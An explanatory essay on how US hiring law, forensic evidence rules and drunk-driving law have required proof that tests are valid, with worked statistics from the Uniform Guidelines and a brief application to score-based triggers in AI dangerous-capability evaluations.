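# How US law has demanded proof that tests are valid, in hiring and forensic science, and what this implies for AI evaluation triggers

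## What it means for the law to ask whether a test is valid

A test is valid to the degree that evidence supports how people interpret and use its scores. US courts and legislatures have had to deal with validity in three main settings: employers' tests of workers and applicants, the comparisons forensic examiners use to link a bullet or a fingerprint to its source, and the machines police use to measure alcohol on a driver's breath. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence, where a developer's legal duties may depend on how an AI system scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

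The best-known employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), concerned labourers at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company restricted its Black workers there to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. From September of that year, a labourer without a high school education could transfer to an "inside" job, in operations, maintenance or the laboratory, by passing two tests. One was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, intended as a measure of general intelligence, and the other was the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. It had made no meaningful study of whether its requirements were related to job performance. A vice president testified only that the company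 thought they would generally improve the work force. These facts come from the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

Suppose a labourer seeking a transfer to maintenance work scores two points below the company's cutoff on the Wonderlic. The company's only evidence against him is the number of questions he answered correctly. To justify refusing the transfer, it has to make four assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others were true: that he would score about the same on another day, that the score reflects general intelligence, that maintenance work requires that kind of intelligence, and that the minimum score needed to do the work is near the median for high school graduates.

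### Reliability, calibration, cut-offs and errors

Reliability is the consistency of a test's results when someone repeats it. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of a manual for judges, give the example of a scale that always reports the same weight for the same object. The scale is perfectly reliable even if every reading is too high. A polygraph may also record pulse and blood pressure consistently, but it is not a valid lie detector unless those measurements correlate with lying. So a test can be reliable without being valid, though an erratic test cannot support much of an inference about anything. Lawyers use "reliability" more loosely. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court's leading decision on scientific testimony, the justices used "evidentiary reliability" to mean roughly trustworthiness, and distinguished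 it from statistical consistency.

To calibrate an instrument, a technician compares its readings with a reference whose true value is already known, then usually corrects for any difference. A breath machine, for example, can be calibrated by feeding it gas with a known concentration of alcohol. Calibration can correct a consistent error, such as a scale that always reads heavy, but it can't fix readings that scatter. It also requires a reference, and there is no standard unit of general intelligence, which is one reason psychologists had to find other ways to support their tests.

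A cut-off score is the score at which the consequence of a test changes, such as from fail to pass. Reliability matters a good deal here because people near the cut-off may land on either side of it by chance. The standard error of measurement describes how much one person's scores usually vary over repeated testing. If it were three points on the Wonderlic, scoring two points below the cut-off would be weak evidence that the labourer belonged there. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a death penalty case. States may not execute intellectually disabled offenders, and Florida had set an IQ score above which no one could count as disabled. As Kaye and Stern recount, the Court listed reasons why one person's score varies, including health, practice, the examiner's demeanour and lucky guesses, and held that a state must allow for this variation when it sets the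 cut-off.

Where a test sorts cases into two classes, it can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the test wrongly reports as positive, and the false negative rate is the share of true positives that it misses. Kaye and Stern give the counts behind a home pregnancy test that its manufacturer advertised as 99.5 per cent accurate under laboratory conditions:

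| | Actually pregnant | Actually not pregnant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive result | 197 | 0 |
| Negative result | 1 | 2 |

The advertised figure is arithmetically correct, since 199 of the 200 results were right. The false negative rate was 1 in 198, or about 0.5 per cent. The false positive rate was 0 in 2, which is nearly worthless as evidence because a test that was wrong for half of all women who were not pregnant would still get both results right a quarter of the time. The single accuracy figure did not show that the manufacturer had almost no data on false positives.

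People also tend to misread a false positive rate as the share of positive results that are wrong. When the thing sought is rare, most positive results can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 blood samples contain a drug, and the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. About 50 of the 990 clean samples will test positive, along with at most 10 that contain the drug, so more than four in five positive results will be wrong.

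Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. If a passing score at Duke Power counted as a positive, meaning "able to do the job", then a capable labourer who failed was a false negative. A higher cut-off would have kept out more people who could not do the work, but also more people who could. To reduce both errors, the company would have needed a better test. Nobody can therefore justify a cut-off by statistics alone, because someone has to judge which error is worse and by how much.

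### Three kinds of evidence and one argument

Psychologists worked out the standard vocabulary for validity in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of it. The simplest kind of evidence, called criterion-related, is a correlation between test scores and an independent measure of the outcome of interest, such as later job performance. In the paper's example, a worker's score on a test of manipulating blocks may predict something the employer cares about, even though the employer does not care about that skill itself.

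It is hard to show that test scores predict job performance. Performance is usually measured by supervisors' ratings, and Kaye and Stern point out that a plaintiff may question whether those ratings are unbiased and reflect what the job requires. Hiring by test score also hides the relationship between scores and performance. Kaye and Stern imagine a tutoring firm that hires only people with near-perfect scores on college entrance examinations. High scorers may well make better tutors, but the firm's records can't show this because it has no low scorers for comparison. A weak correlation among people already hired could therefore mean either that the test predicts performance poorly or that the range of scores is too narrow to show the relationship. Statisticians can correct for the narrow range, but only by making assumptions that an opponent may dispute.

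Content validity requires different evidence, that the test's tasks are a representative sample of the tasks that matter. Duke Power could have listed what maintenance workers did in a normal month and asked candidates to carry out a fair selection of it. The company would not have needed to show that scores correlated with job performance, because the behaviour in the test is itself what the employer wants. It would have needed to defend the list and the sampling. A work sample made up only of easy jobs, or of jobs that newcomers learn in their first week, would not represent the work.

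Construct validity matters when a test is supposed to measure an underlying trait or ability that nobody can observe directly. Suppose an employer wants conscientious staff and gives applicants a personality questionnaire. No single outcome is the same thing as conscientiousness, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether scores agree with what colleagues report and are unrelated to things that should be irrelevant, like reading speed. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people answered the same questions under different instructions, once to tell the truth and once to look good to an employer. A wide difference between the two sets of scores limits how much they can reveal about anyone's usual character. Similarly, if coaching raises test scores without raising performance outside the test, the test is a poor measure of the ability. The claim that the Wonderlic measures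 general intelligence is about construct validity, and an employer who proved it would still have to show that the job needed general intelligence.

The 1955 paper presents these as separate types of validity, but the profession has since moved to a single concept. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who did much to bring this about, described validity as one overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. He included content, prediction and the consequences of testing in that judgement. The American Psychological Association adopted this view in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a code of practice it shares with the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The code's 2014 edition treats the older types as sources of evidence for one conclusion,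 and calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect because what people validate is an interpretation of scores for a particular use. AERA and NCME have been consulting their members on a revision. Employment lawyers still work largely with the three older labels because federal agencies wrote them into their guidelines in 1978.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned the unified view into a procedure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets it out in four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In the power station case, the inference is that a labourer who scores below the median would do the inside job badly. The conditions are the assumptions listed earlier, from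 the stability of his score to the position of the pass mark. Duke Power had little evidence for them, and there was evidence against them, since employees who had neither finished school nor taken the tests were performing satisfactorily in departments that now required one or the other. At the fourth step, the company would have had to give up the inference or keep only a weaker version.

On a rival account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka trace to the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, validity belongs to the instrument rather than to interpretations of its scores. An instrument is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the differences in its readings. This account fits a breath machine rather well, and it usefully separates whether a measurement is true from whether a policy is wise. But the argument-based view seems more useful for legal purposes, because litigation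 is nearly always about something that somebody did with a score. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give an example from hiring. A system accurately predicts how long employees stay, and the employer reads a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. People also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so an accurate forecast of departure does not establish that the system measured diligence, let alone that rejection was justified.

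### Three legal settings

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment discrimination statute, an employer can be liable for using a test. Validity becomes an issue once workers show that the test has an adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group than for another. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs*. An employer does not have to justify a useless test that excludes every group equally. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the statute covers AI systems that screen job applicants just as it covered paper tests. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The agency has since sent the White House a proposal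 to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would leave the statute in place, since only Congress can repeal it.

Evidence law governs what a jury may hear. Before a firearms examiner testifies that a cartridge case came from the defendant's gun, the defence can ask the judge to exclude the testimony. The prosecution, as the side offering it, must then persuade the judge that the method is sound and that the examiner applied it properly. Presidential science advisers later proposed the term "foundational validity" for the soundness of the method. If the judge is not persuaded, the jury does not hear the opinion, but nobody is liable for having used the method. Otherwise the examiner may testify, and the defence can still argue to the jury that the evidence deserves little weight.

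Drunk-driving law goes further. Under a per se offence, a driver whose measured alcohol level reaches the statutory limit, 0.08 in most states, is guilty whether or not the alcohol impaired the driving. The legislature has already decided both the cut-off and the consequence of reaching it. A defendant can still dispute the measurement, by questioning whether the machine was in order and whether the officer used it correctly. Validity in the ordinary sense matters earlier, when scientists check breath readings against the alcohol in blood samples.

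The same breath machine could come up in all three settings. A bus company that rejected applicants because of its readings would have to defend the practice only if it rejected a much larger share of one group than of others. It would do so after the rejections, with its records of many applicants in evidence. A prosecutor in an assault trial who wanted to prove that the defendant was drunk might have to defend the method to a judge before the jury heard the number. In a per se prosecution, the number is an element of the crime, and the arguments are about the machine's maintenance and the procedure followed on a particular night. A finding in one setting therefore does not automatically carry over to another. A judge who admits a reading decides only that jurors may consider it, not that a bus company may use it in hiring or that a legislature was right to punish people for it.

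An evaluation trigger is a rule that imposes a duty or restriction when an AI system gets a certain result on an evaluation. This is typically a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks. A result above the cut-off might oblige the developer to tighten security or delay a release. Duke Power faced the same gap between score and consequence. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a specific dataset and problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. A false negative leaves a dangerous system without the safeguard, while a false positive burdens a harmless one. The decisions on hiring tests, forensic comparison and breath machines are the nearest US precedents for deciding who should have to prove that such a score means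 what the rule assumes it means, and how strong that proof should be.

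## Who must prove that a hiring test measures what the job requires

The lower courts in the power station case asked why Duke Power had adopted its requirements. They found no showing that the company meant to discriminate, and a majority of the appeals judges concluded that the requirements therefore did not violate Title VII. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the Supreme Court instead asked whether the requirements were related to the work, and it put the burden of proving this on the company.

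### What the Court required of Duke Power

Since 1955 the company had required a high school education for a first job in any department except Labor. In 1965, when it stopped restricting Black workers to that department, it extended the requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of it. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new hires for any other department to pass two aptitude tests. The plant had 95 employees, and 13 of the 14 who were Black brought the case.

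The figures on unequal effect in the opinion's footnotes came from outside Duke Power's plant. Chief Justice Warren Burger cited the 1960 census, in which 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men in North Carolina had completed high school. For the tests, he cited an EEOC finding from another case, in which 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. But all the appeals judges had agreed that white workers at Duke Power did far better on the company's requirements, and Burger attributed the gap to the inferior, segregated schools that Black workers had attended.

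Duke Power's own promotion records also counted against the diploma requirement. Between July 1965 and November 1966, people without a diploma made up nearly the same share of the white employees the company promoted as of its white workforce. If a diploma predicted good work, graduates should have received more than their share of promotions. Promotion is a crude measure of performance, but the company had no validation study or other better evidence to support the requirement.

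The company relied on section 703(h) of Title VII, which lets an employer act on the results of a "professionally developed ability test" unless the employer designs, intends or uses the test to discriminate. It argued that buying a reputable test was enough. Under the EEOC's 1966 guidelines, however, a test had to measure what the particular job required, and the test maker's expertise did not prove that it did. Burger found support for the EEOC's view in the Senate debates. Several senators had feared that the bill would outlaw any test on which white applicants did better, because a hearing examiner in Illinois had suggested as much in a case against Motorola. Senator John Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed tests. The bill's supporters defeated his first version, arguing that it would protect bad tests along with good ones, and accepted a second. Burger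 concluded that Congress had meant to protect only job-related tests.

An employer may not use a requirement that excludes Black workers at a substantially higher rate than white workers, even with good intentions, unless it can show that the requirement is related to job performance. Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". He did not decide whether Duke Power could have tested labourers for the job above the one they wanted, because the company had not shown a genuine business need to do so.

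The opinion is much less clear about how close the relationship between the test and the job has to be. Burger wrote of "business necessity", of a "manifest relationship" to the employment, and of "a reasonable measure of job performance". These are different standards, since a company might reasonably prefer mechanics who score well on the Bennett even if its business doesn't depend on hiring them. Much of the later argument, including in 2026, is about which of the three phrases should set the standard.

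### The burden of proof from 1975 to 1991

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a case about a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, set out three steps for proving a claim under *Griggs*. The workers must first show that a test selects people in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicants. The employer must then prove that the test is job related. If it succeeds, the workers can still show that another method would serve the employer's legitimate interests without a similar racial effect, which is evidence that the test was a pretext for discrimination. The mill had a validation study, but the Court found it inadequate. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but warned that if courts applied the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly, employers would have to choose between an impossibly expensive study and a quota.

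A year later, in *Washington v. Davis*, Black applicants rejected by the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a written test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. Title VII had not covered the force when they sued, so they relied on the Constitution. The Court ruled against them, holding that a test's unequal effect does not violate equal protection unless the plaintiff proves a discriminatory purpose. The duty to justify a test therefore comes from a statute. Congress could repeal that statute, and an opponent could argue that the duty conflicts with the Constitution.

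In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer can't avoid having to justify a test by balancing the numbers at a later stage. Candidates for promotion to supervisor in a state welfare department first had to pass a written examination, and 206 of 259 white candidates (80 per cent) did so, against 26 of 48 Black candidates (54 per cent). The state then chose among those who had passed, and promoted 23 per cent of all Black candidates and 14 per cent of all white ones. It argued that a process with this "bottom line" could not be discriminatory. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, because Title VII protects individuals, and a candidate who fails an unjustified test gains nothing when someone else of the same race is promoted.

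In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that adverse impact law covers subjective judgements as well as tests, so employers could not avoid it by giving up tests. White supervisors who relied on their own judgement, with no formal criteria, had refused four times to promote Clara Watson, a Black employee of the Texas bank. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor recognised that employers would find it hard to validate a supervisor's hunch. Writing for four of the eight justices who took part, she proposed making such cases easier for employers to defend: plaintiffs should identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and bear the burden of persuasion throughout, and employers should not always need a formal validation study, even for a standardised test.

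Most of her proposal became law in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most canning-line workers were nonwhite, and most workers in other, generally better-paid jobs were white. The majority held that this contrast alone did not establish a case, and that the workers had to show which hiring practice produced it. The employer then had only to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to disprove it.

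The difference between producing evidence and persuading a court matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, as it often is with tests. Suppose two psychologists disagree about whether the Wonderlic predicts success in maintenance work, and the judge finds them equally credible. The employer loses under *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, which require it to prove that the test is job-related, but wins under *Wards Cove*, which requires it only to produce evidence.

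Congress reversed that part of *Wards Cove* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which for the first time wrote disparate-impact liability (liability for a practice's unequal effects) into the text of Title VII. A case now proceeds in three steps:

1. The worker demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
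2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by demonstrating that an alternative practice would have less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The Act defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the employer again loses at the second step if the evidence is evenly balanced. Workers must still identify the particular practice they are challenging, but they may challenge a selection process as a whole if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". It said only that it meant to codify those concepts as the Supreme Court had used them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions did not use them consistently.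 The Act also banned adjusting test scores, or setting different cut-off scores, on the basis of race.

### New Haven throws out a test

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain in its fire department. The lieutenant's exam was passed by 25 of 43 white candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough on either exam for the vacancies then open. The city refused to use the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue over the disparity. A group of firefighters who had done well, all white except for one Hispanic firefighter, then sued the city over that decision.

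The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), by five votes to four. Discarding results because of the race of the people who passed is intentional discrimination, which Title VII also forbids. An employer may do it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Everyone accepted that the pass rates were unequal enough for the first statutory step, but New Haven would have been liable only if the examinations were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority saw no strong evidence of either. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought there were good reasons to doubt the examinations, including the 60 per cent weight that a union contract gave to the written part.

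After *Ricci*, evidence of validity protects the people who passed a test as well as the employer who set it. An employer that knows its test is job related has no lawful reason to discard the results. If the employer doesn't know whether the test is job related, it may be sued whether it uses the results or discards them.

### How large a difference has to be

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity a worker must show at the first step. The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted a rule of thumb in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

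Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test and 20 of 50 Black applicants do. The pass rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so the ratio between them is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio would be the same if 6 of 10 white applicants and 2 of 5 Black applicants had passed, but then one more pass among the Black applicants would make the two rates equal.

A significance test takes account of the numbers. It measures the gap between two pass rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, against the variation one would expect by chance if both groups were equally likely to pass:

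*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes and *p* is the pass rate for both groups combined. In the larger example, *p* is 80/150, or 0.53, and the expected variation is about 0.086, so a gap of 0.20 gives a *z* of 2.3. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. In the smaller example, the expected variation is 0.27 and *z* is only 0.7, so the gap would be unremarkable. Statisticians would use an exact calculation for groups this small, which leads to the same conclusion. Courts often look for a *z* of at least two or three, a benchmark the Supreme Court mentioned in a jury selection case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977).

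| | Group with higher rate | Group with lower rate | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger example | 60 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| Smaller example | 6 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| Connecticut's written examination | 206 of 259 | 26 of 48 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| New Haven's captain's examination, white and Black candidates | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| A very large employer | 9,000 of 10,000 | 8,800 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

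The two measures can disagree in either direction. New Haven's captain's examination falls well below four-fifths, but so few people took it that chance could easily have produced the gap. The very large employer in the last row comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would very rarely produce its two-point difference. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

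Neither figure is evidence about validity. Choosing applicants by coin toss would satisfy the four-fifths rule in the long run, and an excellent test might fail it. The ratio only determines whether the employer must produce evidence that the test works.

### The case against validation duties

Federal support for this scheme began to collapse in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June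 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Executive agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts need not follow them.

Its answer was no. The argument starts from *Washington v. Davis*, under which the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Almost every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who might be liable for unequal results always has a reason to adjust them by race, as New Haven did. The government may not discriminate by race, so it may not pressure private employers to do so either.

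The office proposed to save the disparate-impact provisions, rather than conclude that they were void, by reading them as a way of detecting hidden intent, an idea Justice Antonin Scalia had raised in *Ricci*. An unequal effect would lead to liability only where the circumstances strongly suggested deliberate discrimination. The office found support in two later decisions on other statutes. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims but insisted on safeguards so that defendants would not resort to quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court read a Voting Rights Act provision on discriminatory results as covering only results that give rise to a strong inference of intent.

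On this reading, each of the three statutory steps becomes harder for workers. First, they must plead and prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than schooling or some other outside factor. Second, an employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be job related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Third, the alternative must be equally effective, taking its cost into account, and the employer wins if that is reasonably debatable.

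The office also called the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. Under those rules, using a procedure with adverse impact is discrimination unless the employer has validated it as the Guidelines prescribe. The office counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content validity study and 25 for a construct validity study. It quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer. The Guidelines require a study only where there is adverse impact, but the office replied that an employer often can't know whether there is any until it has analysed its results by race. For a firm that can't afford a study, or litigation over whether the study was adequate, the only cheap way to avoid liability is to eliminate the disparity.

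### Replies to the argument

This worry about quotas is serious and older than the opinion, as Blackmun's warning shows. But Congress and the Court have since blocked the most obvious shortcuts. Since *Teal*, employers cannot excuse an unjustified test by balancing the final numbers. The 1991 Act prohibits race-based adjustment of scores, and under *Ricci*, successful candidates can sue when an employer discards results because of race. The office answered in a footnote that New Haven took race-based action even though it faced no real likelihood of liability, which shows how strong the pressure is. New Haven acted, however, five years before the Court announced the rule that made such action so risky. The office offered no figures on how often employers have done the same since, so the size of the effect is a matter of conjecture.

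There is a deeper disagreement about what counts as a race-based decision. Suppose two tests cost the same and predict performance equally well, and an employer chooses one because it excludes far fewer Black applicants. In the office's view, even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet under the third statutory step, an employer is liable for refusing such an alternative. The office tried to reconcile the two by treating the refusal as evidence of bad intent. The majority in *Ricci* was more permissive, saying that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

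The presumption that tests are job related is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power used a high school graduation requirement and aptitude tests, both of which are on the office's list. A vice president thought they would generally improve the workforce, which sounds like a rational business purpose. The office suggested that *Griggs* is really explained by a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced new tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground. Burger left in place the finding of no discriminatory intent, held that the absence of intent did not matter, and put the burden of proof on the employer. The 1991 Act then referred back to *Griggs* for the meaning of "job related". The office's opinion seems stronger as a prediction of where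 the present Supreme Court may go, given *Callais*, than as an account of what the Court and Congress have already done.

Burrows, the former EEOC chair, defends the existing rule. She argues that disparate-impact law protects qualified workers of every background because it requires any screening device to measure what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees that white and male workers can bring these claims too. Burrows is particularly concerned about automated screening, which can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer in that position would struggle to prove job-relatedness under the 1991 Act, but under the presumption it might never have to find out why its system rejects people.

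The complaint about paperwork is reasonable regardless of the constitutional argument. Seventy-eight essential items across three kinds of study are a lot for a small firm, even if no single study needs all of them. Some are routine, such as the average and spread of scores, and an outsider could hardly judge whether a study was sound without them. A regulator who found the list excessive could shorten it and still leave the burden of proof with the employer.

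### The law in December 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026. OPM said the change brought its regulations into line with the June opinion. The law firm NT Lakis points out that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures. The EEOC's copy of the Guidelines, which covers private employers, remained in force after the change.

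The EEOC plans to withdraw its copy of the Guidelines in two parts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), one rule would rescind the interpretive portions, which describe how to validate a test. The agency projected that this rule would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would rescind the duty to keep records and must go through public comment. The plan has two parts because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the agency's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges. Its account of validation was therefore always an interpretation of the statute that courts could accept or reject. In October, Law360 reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December,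 and the Guidelines remained in effect.

The EEOC has moved faster on related measures. The rescission of its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action appeared in the Federal Register on 6 July. On 28 October it voted to rescind, with immediate effect, its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records. Its Republican majority had also voted in July, two to one, to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. In *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, Olson and Savage (2026) report that Lucas argued the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, while Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, accused her colleagues of "kneecapping its ability to protect workers".

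Those reports cover a company's employees, not people who applied and failed. The records that employers should keep under the Guidelines are more useful in a dispute about a test, because they allow an analysis of each selection procedure by race, sex and ethnicity. The worker must first prove the disparity, and the employer holds the data needed to do so. If the recordkeeping duty ends and employers stop collecting the data, some workers with good claims may never reach the question of validity.

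None of this alters Title VII. The three steps are in the statute, private plaintiffs can still sue under it, and *Griggs*, *Albemarle*, *Teal* and *Ricci* remain binding on the lower courts. Some state and local law is moving the other way. The National Law Review describes a growing number of jurisdictions that apply their own disparate-impact standards or require bias audits of automated hiring tools. A bias audit need not test validity. New York City's, for example, compares selection rates between groups but does not test whether the tool predicts performance.

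Judges will have to decide how much weight to give the competing federal interpretations. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave the EEOC's guidelines "great deference", but in *Loper Bright* (2024) it held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. They therefore need not defer to either the agency's old interpretation or the Office of Legal Counsel's new one. The National Law Review says courts may well keep using the Guidelines' principles after rescission, since they reflect decades of validation research and precedent, and advises employers to keep their studies. Judges still need some standard for proving that a test is job related, and the Guidelines contain the most detailed one that federal agencies have written.

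## How the Uniform Guidelines define proof of validity

Congress never specified what evidence proves that a test is job related. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) describe that evidence in about 25 pages of regulations. The Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the same text. The Labor Department's copy was removed on 26 October 2026, when the repeal of its affirmative action rules for federal contractors took effect, HR Daily Advisor reported. Most of the rules use the word "should". The agencies defined this as action necessary for compliance, but accepted that employers sometimes have other options.

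Suppose a manufacturer hires maintenance workers with a test of mechanical reasoning, and Black applicants pass at well under four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The company can replace the test with a procedure that has no adverse impact, or it can validate the test. If a validation study is impossible or unnecessary, the company can try to justify the test on other grounds that federal law allows. If it switches to informal interviews and they also have an adverse impact, it must eliminate the impact, convert the interviews to a scored format that it can validate, or find another legal justification.

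### Job analysis and the choice of study

A company that decides to validate a test normally begins with a job analysis, a detailed description of the work. For maintenance workers, it might list diagnosing faults, replacing parts and keeping a log, with a measure of each task's importance. The company then chooses among three kinds of study. The last column of the table gives the Office of Legal Counsel's count of the items that the regulations mark "essential" for the written report on each kind of study.

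| Study | What the employer has to show | Where it runs into trouble | "Essential" items |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Criterion-related | Scores correlate with a measure of important job performance | Few workers, a narrow range of scores, or biased ratings | 34 |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of important work | Tests of general traits, and skills that people learn on the job | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a trait, and the trait matters for important work | It normally needs a criterion-related study as well | 25 |

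### Comparing scores with performance

A criterion-related study needs enough workers for a statistically significant result, a reasonable spread of scores and performance, and an unbiased measure of how well people do the job. With only a dozen maintenance workers, the company could not feasibly run such a study, and it has no duty to hire more people to make one possible. It may combine jobs that involve substantially the same major tasks, or join other employers in a cooperative study.

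The measure of performance has to represent important work. A company can use production, errors, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it shows that they matter in its business. Supervisors' ratings need more care because they may be biased. The company must also guard against test scores influencing the ratings, because a supervisor who knows that someone scored well may rate that person generously, and the study would then partly measure the supervisor's faith in the test.

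The EEOC generally treats a test as related to performance if the correlation is significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large no more than one time in twenty. Suppose the manufacturer looks up the scores of 90 maintenance workers it has hired with the test. Supervisors who have not seen the scores rate the workers, and the correlation between scores and ratings, *r*, is 0.22. The significance test for *n* workers is:

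*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.22 × √88 / √(1 − 0.0484) ≈ 2.1

With 90 workers, *t* has to exceed about 1.99, so the result just qualifies. The relationship is still weak, because the square of the correlation is 0.048, which means test scores account for about 5 per cent of the variance in ratings. If scores and ratings both follow a normal curve, a worker in the top half on the test has about a 57 per cent chance of being in the top half of the ratings, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from 0.01, which is practically no relationship, to 0.41, which would be very good for a hiring test.

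The same correlation among 60 workers would have given a *t* of 1.7 and failed. Among 1,000 workers, a correlation of only 0.07 would pass while explaining about half of one per cent of the variance. Significance is therefore weak evidence that a test is useful, so the agencies closely review a low correlation from a large sample if the test has a large adverse impact, though they set no minimum correlation. They also closely review sole reliance on a test that relates to only one of many duties.

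### Correcting for the people the company did not hire

The manufacturer has ratings only for people who did well enough on the test to get the job, and this narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Its statistician can estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. If *u* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the 90 workers' scores, and *u* is 1.5, the usual correction gives:

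*r*c = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)) = (0.22 × 1.5) / √(1 + 0.0484 × 1.25) ≈ 0.32

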